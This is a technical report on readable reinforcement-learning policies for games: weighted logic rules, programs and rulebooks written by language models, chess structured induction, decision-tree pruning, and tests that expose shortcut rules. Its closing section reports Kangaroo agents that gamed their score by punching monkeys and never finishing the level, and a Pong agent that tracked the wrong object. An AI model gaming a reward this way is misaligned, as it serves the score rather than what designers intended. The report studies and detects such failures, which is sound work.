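Two clauses for a game with a key and an enemy might look like this, with made-up weights:

```
0.9  jump       :- close(player, enemy).
0.6  move_right :- right_of(key, player).
```

A condition can be partly true. If the enemy is fairly near, `close` might have the value 0.8. If the jumping rule has a weight of 0.9, jumping then scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the key is to the right, moving right scores 0.6. The agent turns the scores into probabilities, so jumping is somewhat more likely than moving right. Small changes in a weight cause small changes in these probabilities, so a gradient exists.

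The output reads like instructions, but a reader has to weigh the clauses against each other to know what the agent will do. The rules can also only use conditions that someone has defined, and some skills, such as dodging a moving enemy, are awkward to write as clauses.

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) responded to this last problem in *BlendRL*, which mixes a set of weighted rules with a neural network that works from pixels:

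$$\pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\pi_{\text{network}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - b(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{rules}}(a \mid s)$$

The number b(s), between 0 and 1, is the network's share of the decision in state s, and the agent learns it along with everything else. A language model proposes the rules. In Kangaroo, for example, the rules can handle the climb towards the top while the network handles nearby enemies. The network makes part of the policy unreadable. A reader can see when the network mostly determines the action, but not why it favours that action, and editing a rule has little effect in states where b(s) is close to 1.

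### Making the program commit during training

Soft programs can lose much of their skill when they harden, and Hu and colleagues measured this loss. Their programs are chains of tests. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the features with zero, then leads either to an action or to the rest of the chain. An earlier method, π-PRL (Qiu and Zhu, 2022), trains a blend of chains of different lengths. It then keeps the most probable length, makes the tests strict and trains the remaining program a little further.

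The table gives average scores on three tasks: the key-and-door game DoorKey, a running robot that has to clear hurdles, and a four-legged robot in a maze. The first three columns of scores are for π-PRL, and the last is for DiPRL, the method Hu and colleagues propose.

| Task | Soft program | Just after hardening | After further training | DiPRL's final program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
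| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL starts from the same blend but penalises indecision about the length. It measures indecision by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

Here p_d is the probability that the program has d levels. If three lengths have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03, and keeping only the first discards half of the blend. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11, and only 2 percent is lost. In general, the discarded share m satisfies

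$$m \le 1 - e^{-H}$$

and the change in return from choosing a single length is at most proportional to m. Driving the entropy down before the end of training therefore limits the damage.

But if the program commits too early, it settles on a poor structure before trying better ones. DiPRL begins with almost no penalty and raises it whenever the entropy is above a small target. When Hu and colleagues set the target to exactly zero, the DoorKey score fell from 0.95 to 0.61.

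Entropy measures only how settled the choice of length is. The tests also change from gradual to strict, which can lower the score too. On the hurdles task, π-PRL had already settled almost completely on one length, with an entropy of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it still lost more than a thousand points. DiPRL did well on that task, but the formula above does not explain why. In the maze, the soft π-PRL program still scored higher than DiPRL's final one, so readable rules came with a lower score there.

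Hu and colleagues also ran VIPER on the simpler tasks, with trees of up to six levels. VIPER scored higher than DiPRL on Acrobot and MountainCar, tied on CartPole, and did much worse on DoorKey (0.55 against 0.95) and LunarLander (164 against 260). Direct training is therefore not clearly better than distillation. DiPRL also had an advantage in this comparison, because each of its tests can combine every feature.

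Such tests make programs short but harder to picture. One of DiPRL's programs for CartPole has a single test and reaches the maximum score of 500:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*spin > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

With the cart centred, nothing moving and the pole leaning 0.05 to the right, the sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the agent pushes right. A reader can check this with a calculator, but guessing the action without one is difficult when the pole leans one way and swings the other. The programs in the main CartPole experiment were longer, averaging between four and five levels. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find them readable.

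### A language model that writes the policy

Language models offer a very different route, because they can write a whole program at once and need no gradient through it. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write Python policies for six Atari games. One run goes like this:

1. The model receives the format of the object list, the allowed actions, the opening state and some general advice on writing controllers. It gets no rules of the game and no example of good play.
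2. It writes a function that takes the current objects, with their positions and velocities, and returns an action.
3. The function plays one game without any further help from the model.
4. The model receives its program, a record of the play and the score, and writes a revised program.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until 20 games are over. The system keeps the program that scored best, which may not be the last.

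In one Pong run, a program that steered towards the ball's current height lost by 8 points. It also held the paddle still whenever it was within 8 pixels of its target. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model's next version, slightly simplified here, won by 18:

```python
def policy(ball, player):
    target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
    if player.y < target - 4:
        return "DOWN"
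    elif player.y > target + 4:
        return "UP"
    else:
        return "STAY"
```

The positions are the centres of the objects, and `ball.dy` is how far the ball moves down the screen in one step. If the ball and the paddle are both at height 100 and the ball is falling by 3 pixels a step, the old program keeps the paddle still, while the new one aims for 115 and moves it down. A reader can also see that the new program ignores bounces, so its target can lie outside the court when the ball is near the top or bottom edge.

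Revisions often made the programs worse. Across 360 games, 72 percent scored below the best earlier game in the same run, which is why step 5 matters. The best program typically appeared around the fifth game. None of the programs crashed or returned an invalid action.

Ahmed and colleagues compared these programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After 100,000 steps of training, the networks scored lower than the programs on all six games. After 20 million steps, the networks led on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the programs still led on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The Pong program needed 25,312 steps and seven calls to the language model. All these scores come from the best single game in each run, so they may overstate how well a program plays on average.

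A language model that chose every move itself did far worse than the finished program. It lost at Pong by 17 points and took 1.29 seconds per action, compared with 11 microseconds for the program.

For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, write 14 named quantities, such as the body's tilt or a regular rhythm for the legs. A random search then found how strongly each quantity should drive each motor, which makes 84 fitted numbers for the running robot HalfCheetah. The quantities are readable, but the table of weights is not much easier to read than a small network. HalfCheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. On Hopper and Walker2d, where Kohler and colleagues' small trees had failed, the programs scored well even though the robots covered only about 1.5 and 3 metres, because those tasks also reward staying upright.

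*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) addresses the illegal moves that language models often attempt in board games. Such moves accounted for 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. Lou and colleagues had the same model write code that checks its moves, and then had it write the entire policy.

Their system keeps many versions of the program in a branching tree and repeatedly picks one for the model to improve. The choice is partly random, so promising versions get the most attention without shutting out the rest. A version that makes an illegal move scores 0. Otherwise, its score is

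$$H = 0.5 + 0.5\,r$$

where r is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1. A program thus earns half the marks for obeying the rules and the other half for playing well. Training took about 89 rounds per game on average.

On 16 one-player text games, including 2048, Blackjack and Frozen Lake, the finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, a much larger OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, earned 0.844 by choosing each move itself. The programs' lead is small, and GPT-5.2 did better on five games, while the programs did better on three and the two tied on eight. The programs had a much clearer advantage in running cost. Testing GPT-5.2 with and without high reasoning cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing, excluding the one-time cost of writing them for each game.

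Lou and colleagues did not try full code policies on two-player games, where a good move often depends on what the opponent will do next. In those games, the language model still chose the moves and the code only checked them.

### A rulebook in ordinary language

A language model can also write its rules as plain text and consult them while it plays. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes such an agent, built around Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agent started with an empty rulebook and the list of allowed actions, and it received a reward only for winning.

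On each turn, the model judges how promising the position is, uses the rulebook to predict the results of its leading candidate moves, and picks the move with the best predicted result. After play, it compares won and lost games and writes a new rulebook, with one part for the rules of the game and another for strategy. The general design calls for a new rulebook after every game, but in the experiments the model updated it every five games. Reinforcement learning also adjusted the model's weights according to wins and losses.

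One rule the agent wrote for Minesweeper is "A cell with value '0' triggers automatic revelation of all adjacent unrevealed cells". The rule is correct and useful, because opening a cell with no mines around it clears a whole area. The strategy notes include the game's basic deduction that if a cell shows 2 and has exactly two hidden neighbours, both are mines.

Other entries are wrong. According to the rulebook, a won board contains no hidden cells, but the mines stay hidden when the player wins. In Frozen Lake, where the player has to avoid holes marked H, one entry describes an H as a wall and another describes it as instant defeat. The agent still won 97 percent of its Frozen Lake games because both entries imply that it should avoid H. Wrong rules can persist in this way in code policies too.

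The agent won 54 percent of its games on a small Minesweeper board and 84 percent in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The same model without training won only 26 percent at Minesweeper, even when given the true rules. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that discovering the rules leads to better play than receiving them. But they had also trained the agent's weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of discovering the rules from the effect of training.

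Another experiment better isolates the rulebook's effect. An agent without a rulebook barely improved at Minesweeper, and an agent that wrote its rules once and never revised them improved at first, then got worse. In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained an agent's weights on Frozen Lake, froze them and moved the agent to Minesweeper, where only its rulebook could change. It won 47 percent of its games, not far below the agent trained on Minesweeper.

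### Readability, practice and prior knowledge

The rulebook is the easiest of these to read, but a reader cannot work out the agent's next move from it by hand, because a language model interprets the text. In a hardened tree or a short program, the rules alone determine the action, which also makes the effects of edits more predictable. Anyone can calculate the effect of changing the 5 in the Pong program, but the effect of rewording a rulebook depends on the model.

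An advantage of code from a language model over most trained trees is that it uses names and ideas people already have, such as a predicted position. But it can also be cluttered. Ahmed and colleagues print a program for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The program contains four tests on the bird's vertical speed, but three have no effect because the bird does not flap whatever their result. A reader who assumed that all four mattered would overestimate the importance of speed.

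A person can understand some programs without being able to work out by hand what they will do. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write policies for 19 tasks. For navigation in random grids, it wrote programs that estimate where each move is likely to lead and then calculate a route at every step. A programmer would recognise the method at once, but would need a computer to find out which way the agent will go.

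Language models also need far less practice in the game. In Flappy Bird, the code policy needed about 21,000 steps of practice to survive a full test of 20,000 steps, while PPO needed 2 million to reach a comparable level. Training a readable policy by reinforcement learning avoids a separate distillation stage but doesn't reduce the practice. DiPRL had the same step limit as the networks it was compared with, which was 2 million even for CartPole.

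A language model can learn faster because it starts with relevant knowledge. In DiPRL or the differentiable trees, people choose the features and the form of the program, and everything else comes from the game. In Code to Control, the model receives objects labelled "ball" and "player", which are strong hints to a model trained on text about video games. Its instructions also include general advice to use velocities to anticipate, because a policy that acts on where things are will react too late. The revision that turned an 8-point loss at Pong into an 18-point win used velocities in this way. The record of play may have shown the model when to apply the advice, but the idea was already in its instructions.

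A model's prior knowledge can also include the answer itself. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill checked their policies for this and found one that reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so they switched to a maze of their own. Their random grids were a stronger check, because no description of them existed before the test. The model's programs did as well on these grids as the best reinforcement-learning algorithms, although both failed on two of the five. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that the model used general knowledge of how to solve such problems, in this case standard route-finding methods, and got the details from play. Its programs fell behind on simulated robots that need a precise force at every joint, where such general knowledge helps less.

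## Choosing the concepts and cutting the rules to a readable size

Around 1980, computers could already learn rules that were correct and efficient but impossible to read. Researchers tested learning programs on chess endgames, positions with only a few pieces left on the board. One of these programs, J. R. Quinlan's ID3, built decision trees from positions with known results. For one endgame, its tree classified every position correctly, but chess experts could make no sense of it. The computer scientist Donald Michie called the tree "just a total blackout", as Gaines reports in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*.

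### Splitting a chess problem into named parts

In the University of Edinburgh thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) looked for a way to make such trees readable. The goal was a rule that a person can understand and apply mentally to any position, which is close to what Lipton later called simulatability. Shapiro had practical reasons for wanting such rules. In 1975, productivity at a Hoogovens steel mill dropped after the company installed a highly automated control system. A study found that the operators did not fully understand the system, so they stood back and intervened too late.

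In the harder of Shapiro's two test problems, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The rule has to separate the 129,825 positions that White wins from the rest of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro knew of no one who had written such a rule, and the chess masters he consulted thought it couldn't be done.

Shapiro's method, structured induction, works as follows:

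1. A chess expert splits the question "does White win?" into a few smaller questions, such as whether Black threatens a delayed skewer. (A skewer attacks a piece that has another piece behind it, so that moving the front one exposes the other.)
2. If a programmer can compute the answer to a smaller question from the board in less than a screenful of code, it becomes a basic concept. Otherwise, the expert splits it again.
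3. For each question that the expert has split, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers. ID3 builds a small tree from them, using at most seven concepts. The expert adds more examples wherever the tree goes wrong.
4. The finished tree gets a name, and trees higher up can use it as a single test.

With its abbreviations spelled out, the top tree comes to this:

```
if rook_can_be_captured_safely:        won
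elif black_controls_queening_square:   not won
elif white_is_in_stalemate:            not won
elif simple_delay_to_queening:         not won
elif delayed_skewer_threat:            not won
else:                                  won
```

The last two conditions are the names of other trees. The complete solution has nine trees with 122 nodes in total, and it classifies every position correctly. A chess player can read one tree at a time and compare it with what they know about the game.

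The expert's 36 basic concepts reduce the 209,718 positions to 3,196 different descriptions, because many positions have the same values for all 36. From these descriptions, ID3 could learn a completely correct tree using only 175 examples, without splitting the problem. But Shapiro warned that trees learned this way could be complete and still unreadable, so the expert had to split the problem.

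Gaines later questioned how much the split had achieved. He found the nine small trees fairly hard to understand on their own and incomprehensible once combined. He rewrote them as rules with exceptions, such as "White wins, unless...", which took up much less space. His program then learned a structure of similar size directly from the 3,196 descriptions, without the expert's split. This suggests that a more compact form can replace the split but not the concepts, because his program still used the same 36. Gaines judged for himself how readable the result was, and he wanted chess experts to examine the rarer exceptions.

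### One slanted test or a staircase

The same dependence on concepts appears in Pong with the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle". In a toy version, the ball and the paddle each have four possible heights, numbered 0 to 3 from the top. A tree that can subtract one feature from another needs a single oblique test, `ball.y - player.y < 0`. A tree that can only test one feature at a time has to compare each height with fixed numbers:

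```python
if player.y < 1:   return "STAY"
elif ball.y < 1:   return "UP"
elif player.y < 2: return "STAY"
elif ball.y < 2:   return "UP"
elif player.y < 3: return "STAY"
elif ball.y < 3:   return "UP"
else:              return "STAY"
```

On a plot of the ball's height against the paddle's, the oblique test is a diagonal line and the six single-feature tests form a staircase along it. No tree of such tests can reproduce the rule with fewer than six. For n heights, a tree needs at least 2n − 2 tests, so a court with 150 heights needs 298.

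A coarser staircase with steps of 10 pixels needs only 28 tests and is wrong for about 3 percent of all combinations of heights. But the errors all occur when the ball and the paddle are nearly level, which is most of the time for a paddle that follows the ball. A reader would also have to work out that the 28 tests amount to "the ball is above the paddle".

When Kohler and colleagues distilled networks for Atari games into trees with only single-feature tests, the trees never came close to the networks' scores, however many nodes they had. Letting the trees also test the difference between any two features fixed this for most games.

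They consider such differences easy to understand, since many of them are distances along one axis. The ball's height minus the paddle's is easy to understand, but the fitting routine tries every pair of values, including pairs whose difference means nothing. One test in their program for Seaquest, a submarine game, subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. An oblique test can therefore shorten a program without giving the reader a usable concept.

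### How fast the staircase grows

Garrido-Merchán proved in 2026 how the cost of a staircase grows with the number of features. Suppose that a state has d features, each between 0 and 1, and that all states are equally likely. Dividing each feature into B equal intervals produces a grid of B^d cells. Rules that use only these dividing points have to choose one action for each cell. If the boundary between two actions is slanted, meaning that it depends on at least two features, then

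$$N \ge c_1 B^{d-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{c_2}{B}$$

Here N is the number of cells the boundary crosses, ε is the share of states in which the rules choose the wrong action, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the slant. The bound on N implies the bound on ε. Each cell fills 1/B^d of the space, and in a typical crossed cell, the rules must choose the wrong action for some fixed fraction of the states. Multiplying that fraction of a cell's volume by the number of crossed cells gives an error proportional to 1/B.

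Halving the error therefore means doubling B, which multiplies the number of crossed cells by 2^(d−1). This factor is 2 for two features and 128 for the eight features of the spacecraft task LunarLander.

Garrido-Merchán presents this in the abstract as a lower bound on the number of rules, but the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. If the boundary depends on only two of the eight features, a staircase can leave out the other six and needs only about 2B tests. The bound matters most for tasks like landing a spacecraft, where the right action can depend on position, speed and tilt together.

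In the experiments, the rule lists for LunarLander grew from about 20 clauses to about 300 as B rose from 2 to 12, far fewer than the 36 million cells that 12^7 would suggest. Garrido-Merchán does not treat this result as a test of the formula. Even the longest lists agreed with the network in only about 78 percent of states.

### Relations that carry over to other grid sizes

The choice of concepts also affects whether rules still work when the game changes. Garrido-Merchán tested this in the game DoorKey, using rules taken from networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid. Some rules used relations such as "facing the key" and "the next step on the path to the door", while others used the row and column of each object. Each policy then played on smaller and larger grids without further training. The table gives the median size of each policy and its average return over fifteen training runs, leaving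 out the best and worst quarter.

| Policy | Size | 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause list with relations | 9 clauses | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| CART tree with relations | 17 leaves | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree with relations | 14 leaves | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.979 |
| CART tree with coordinates | 359 leaves | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |
| VIPER tree with coordinates | 387 leaves | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |

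The coordinate trees were more than twenty times as large as the relational ones, played worse on the training grid and never reached the goal on the others. A test like "the agent's column is at least 5" can be true beyond the door on one grid and in front of it on another, while "facing the door" means the same on every grid. Using a tree or a clause list for the relations made little difference.

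The comparison does not show which relations were responsible. The relational policies could all call the hand-written route-finding routine, which works on a grid of any size, while the coordinate trees had to learn to navigate from positions alone. Garrido-Merchán did not test relations such as "the key is two squares to my left" without route-finding, so it is unclear how well policies using only simple relative positions would have transferred.

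### Objects, relations and actions in SCoBots

A person can write a special vocabulary for one game, as Garrido-Merchán did, or start with general relations that suit many games. Delfosse and colleagues took the second approach with SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information has to pass through before it can affect the decision. SCoBots process each state in three layers:

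1. The object layer turns the screen into an object-centric state. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied it.
2. The relation layer applies a fixed set of functions to the objects. They include the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed and velocity, the midpoint between two objects, and the point where one object comes closest to another's path.
3. The action layer chooses a button. During training it is a small neural network, which VIPER then distills into a decision tree.

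In Skiing, where the player steers between pairs of flags, one path through the tree ends in RIGHT because the player is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag. A reader can picture this test on the screen. Trees of this kind also showed that some Pong agents were tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

To find out how much the relations matter, Delfosse and colleagues removed the middle layer and retrained the agents on nine Atari games. The agents that kept their neural network did noticeably worse on only one game, Seaquest, while those with decision trees did worse on six. A network can replace a missing distance because each of its units computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weight of 1 on the ball and −1 on the paddle gives the difference. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate that difference with a series of splits. Each score averages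 only three training runs, so the number of affected games is uncertain, but the pattern fits what Kohler and colleagues found with oblique tests.

With a general vocabulary, the number of relations between pairs of objects grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Delfosse and colleagues therefore let a person remove objects, properties, relations or actions that a game does not need. Colour is useless in Pong, for example, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes the dangerous ghosts from the vulnerable ones. In Kangaroo, a crowded platform game, they kept only the two objects closest to the player and removed several relations and actions. Training time fell from more than 21 hours to about six, and the tree had fewer irrelevant quantities to test.

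### When a needed concept is missing

If the vocabulary lacks something the game depends on, no rule can refer to it. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and a bar on the screen shows how much is left. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn to act on the oxygen level if the object list omits the bar. A tree of any size then has to choose the same action in two states that differ only in oxygen, even if the submarine should surface in one and hunt sharks in the other.

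Ms. Pac-Man's object list omits walls, which causes the same problem. The list gives the distance to a ghost but not whether a wall stands in between. Delfosse and colleagues suggest extending the concepts to cover mazes, possibly with a route-finding method, which the DoorKey clauses already had.

Shapiro's version of ID3 could warn the user about some of these gaps. If two examples had the same values for every concept but different correct answers, the program marked a clash in the tree, which meant that either one of the answers was wrong or the vocabulary was missing something. The same check would work in distillation. If two states have identical object lists but the network chooses different actions, the network is probably using something that the lists omit. Exact matches are rare when positions are measured in pixels, though, so the check would also have to count nearly identical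 states as matches.

A concept can also be dropped because it never varied in the recorded games. INTERPRETER, for example, masks the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. The tree can still play well because its thresholds were fitted to those fixed positions. But if someone moved a ladder, the agent would still try to climb at the old place, much as the coordinate trees fail on a new grid.

### Cuts that leave every action unchanged

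Even with good concepts, automatic fitting usually produces more branches than the policy needs. The safest tests to remove are those that don't affect the agent's choices.

If both answers to a test lead to the same action, a single leaf can replace the test. Trees contain such tests because CART splits the data to make the groups purer, even when the most common action stays the same. It measures impurity with the Gini index:

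$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here p_k is the share of records in the group with action k. Suppose a group has 100 records, 80 with UP and 20 with STAY, so its impurity is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. A test then divides it into 50 records that are all UP and 50 that contain 30 UP and 20 STAY. The impurities are 0 and 0.48, which average 0.24, so CART counts the test as an improvement. But UP is the most common action in both halves, so the agent moves up whatever the test's result. Ringer and Tokic merge such leaves repeatedly, working up the tree, since one merger can make another possible.

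INTERPRETER also rearranges tests when it writes out the program. Kohler and colleagues give an example from Pong in which two of three branches do nothing:

```python
if ball.x - ball.y <= -0.20:
    return "NOOP"
elif player.y - ball.y <= -0.43:
    return "NOOP"
else:
    return "UP"
```

With the tests combined, the program returns "UP" if both differences exceed their thresholds and "NOOP" otherwise. It still has two tests, but a reader can see all the conditions for moving up in one place.

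An impossible branch is one that no state can reach. If earlier tests have established that `ball.y > 100` and `player.y < 80`, then `ball.y - player.y` must be more than 20. A later test for `ball.y - player.y < 15` can never succeed, so everything under its "yes" answer can be deleted. A program can find such branches by carrying the known limits of each feature down the tree and comparing them with each new test. When tests combine several features, a linear-programming solver can check whether any state satisfies all the conditions at once.

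CART does not produce impossible branches, because every leaf contains at least one recorded state. They are more likely to appear after someone edits a tree by hand, or in programs written by a language model. Removing an impossible branch never changes how the agent plays, but a branch that the agent did not visit during a test may still matter in the next game.

### Cuts that change how the agent plays

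After these safe cuts, a tree may still have hundreds of leaves, and shortening it further means changing some of the agent's actions. Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of choosing what to remove, including depth pruning and impurity pruning. Depth pruning cuts off everything below a certain level and gives each new leaf the most common action among its records. Impurity pruning turns a group of records into a single leaf when nearly all of them have the same action. If 95 percent are DOWN and 5 percent are UP, the Gini index is only 0.095, so the group may become a DOWN leaf. This method does not take into account whether the 5 percent are the moments when the agent has to save a point.

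Their own method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, removes the parts of the tree that the agent uses least and checks the reward after each cut:

1. The agent plays, and the algorithm counts how often it visits each node.
2. The algorithm removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, starting with 32 for a tree of 1,024 leaves, and merges any equal leaves.
3. The shorter tree plays again. If its average reward is high enough, the algorithm accepts the cut.
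4. If not, the algorithm divides the batch in half and tries each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary. It sets aside nodes that it cannot remove.
5. When it runs out of candidates, it tries the nodes it set aside again. It stops when none of them can go.

The minimum reward for accepting a cut is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\bigl(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\bigr)$$

where R_{i−1} is the reward of the last accepted tree. The other three quantities depend on R_base, the reward of the original tree:

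$$\Delta = \delta\,|R_{\text{base}}|, \qquad \Phi = R_{\text{base}} - (1-\phi)\,|R_{\text{base}}|, \qquad \Gamma = R_{\text{base}} - \Delta$$

Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest reward allowed at any point. The user sets them through δ and φ. Γ caps the requirement so that one lucky score doesn't make every later cut impossible. The absolute values are needed because some tasks have negative rewards.

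For example, Ringer and Tokic's original tree for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the spacecraft task with adjustable thrust, earned a reward of 236.5. If δ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, then Δ is 47.3, Φ is 118.25 and Γ is 189.2. At one point, the tree had 32 leaves and earned a reward of 206.4. The next tree needs a reward of at least 206.4 − 47.3 = 159.1, which is above the floor Φ and below the ceiling Γ. The tree with 31 leaves earned 168.2, so the algorithm would accept it.

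Each step allows a loss relative to the previous tree, so small losses can add up. With these settings, the required reward could fall to 189.2, then 141.9, then the floor of 118.25, which is half of what the original tree earned. The floor limits the total loss, but the pseudocode in Ringer and Tokic's appendix effectively removes it by taking the lower of Φ and R_{i−1} − Δ, where the formula above takes the higher. A tree that had dropped to 120 could then fall to 72.7 in the next step. Implementing the formula instead prevents this.

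The table shows some of the trees from the LunarLanderContinuous run, with the spread of the rewards after each ±. The original network scored 262 ± 64.

| Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 713 | 218.1 ± 120.1 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87 percent of the original tree's reward with about 3 percent of its leaves. It also did better than the 116-leaf tree from which the algorithm had derived it. Ringer and Tokic saw similar gains on Acrobot and suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit chance patterns in the training data.

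But scores vary so much from game to game that small differences between the trees' averages mean little. Removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered its average by 38 points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 40 points if each average came from 20 games, or about 18 points if each came from 100. Choosing the best of many trees also favours those that were lucky, so the chosen tree should play a new set of games before anyone relies on its score.

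Across the tasks that Ringer and Tokic tried, the reward usually declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. Their method did better than depth and impurity pruning on most tasks. On CartPole, it cut a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the reward.

The reward check protects a rarely visited branch only if the branch is needed in the test games. If a branch prevents a crash in one game out of a thousand, a hundred test games will most likely go just as well without it, and the algorithm will remove it. The algorithm could likewise remove the test that Bastani and colleagues added to correct their Pong tree, because the fault it fixes never appeared in their trial games.

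## Finding rules that conflict with human judgement

A short, readable and successful policy can still contain a rule that makes no sense to someone who knows the game. In the best-documented case, from Pong, Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBots agent that won by about 17 points on average and found that its decisions depended little on the ball.

### A Pong agent that watched the wrong object

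In the state Delfosse and colleagues traced, the tree chose its action by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles. This looks absurd, because the agent has to hit the ball and the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. They then found that the opponent follows the ball with a small delay.

To measure how closely the two heights are correlated, they let a random policy play for 100,000 frames and recorded both every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the points, was 99.6 percent. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order, was 99.5 percent.

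A rough calculation shows why the opponent's paddle is a good enough guide to the ball's height. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a court of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Given a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, a player who sees only the opponent's paddle can estimate the ball's height with a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels. With a 16-pixel paddle, that error seldom loses a point. The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may be more reliable to watch.

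The simple Pong policy from the start of this report can make the same mistake if one name changes:

```python
gap = opponent.y - player.y     # was: ball.y - player.y
```

In the opening state, the opponent's paddle is level with the ball, so both versions compute the same gap and move down. Suppose the opponent returns the ball from y = 115 and then stands still. The ball rises to y = 60 on its way across, while the agent's paddle is at 106. The original policy computes −46 and moves up. The altered one computes 9 and doesn't move, so the ball passes well above the paddle.

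Delfosse and colleagues ran this kind of test on the real agents. They made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and the tree's score fell to the level of random play. The scores of neural networks trained on pixels fell just as far, which suggests that the networks also depended on the opponent. The tree's result alone would be weak evidence of this, because a tree can base its moves on different information from its teacher.

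In a second version, the opponent freezes after each of its shots until the agent hits the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) later tested this version in *HackAtari*. The networks they trained won the normal game by 16.0 points but lost the frozen-opponent game by 12.6. Random play lost by 20.1, so freezing the opponent removed most of the networks' advantage over random play.

### Why the importance maps looked fine

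Before these tests, the evidence about the networks was reassuring. Importance maps for networks trained with two different algorithms highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the network tracked the ball, positioned its own paddle and aimed past the opponent.

The map highlighted the opponent's paddle because the network was using it as a stand-in for the ball, but it would also have highlighted the paddle if the network were using it to decide where to aim, which would be reasonable. The tree is harder to misread in this way because it shows that the agent chooses a move based on the opponent's height minus its own.

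### A procedure for finding suspect rules

The Pong case suggests a procedure that works for other games and other readable policies:

1. List the concepts that each test in the policy uses.
2. Ask whether a competent player would use those concepts for that decision.
3. If not, look for a correlation in the game that makes the odd rule work.
4. Build a game variation that breaks the correlation and changes as little else as possible. Run the policy in it without further training.

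The first step is quick if the policy is short. Kohler and colleagues found the opponent's height in one of the six tests in their Pong program, and a text search for the opponent's name would have located it. In a tree with hundreds of nodes, counting how often each object appears is a reasonable place to start.

For the third step, it helps to record the game under a random policy, as Delfosse and colleagues did. If a skilled agent were playing, its own habits might cause some of the correlations. For example, its paddle would also stay close to the ball.

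The fourth step needs a variation aimed at the particular correlation. CoinRun, a platform game, shows why general variety is not enough. The game generates new levels with new artwork, but in the thousands of levels used for training, the coin always lay at the end, so the agents never had to choose between reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin in 2022, the agents still ran to the end of the level and left the coin behind.

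The source code of Atari games is not publicly available, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. To freeze the Pong opponent, it compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier. If the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's height to what it was when the opponent hit the ball. Two memory cells hold this height. Changing one of them has no effect because the game corrects it at the next step, so whoever builds a variation has to find the cell that controls the paddle.

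### When the score pays for the wrong thing

The Pong rule was a shortcut, and the right response is to make the policy use the ball. Other odd rules use sensible concepts and earn a high score, but the score rewards something the designers did not want. Correcting the concepts would not help with these rules, so someone has to change what the agent is rewarded for or override the rules.

The standard example is the game Kangaroo. According to its documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. The agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. Without human guidance, the SCoBots agents scored 2,777 points, against 52 for random play and 3,035 for a human reference player. This closed about 91 percent of the gap between the random and human scores, but the agents did not complete the level.

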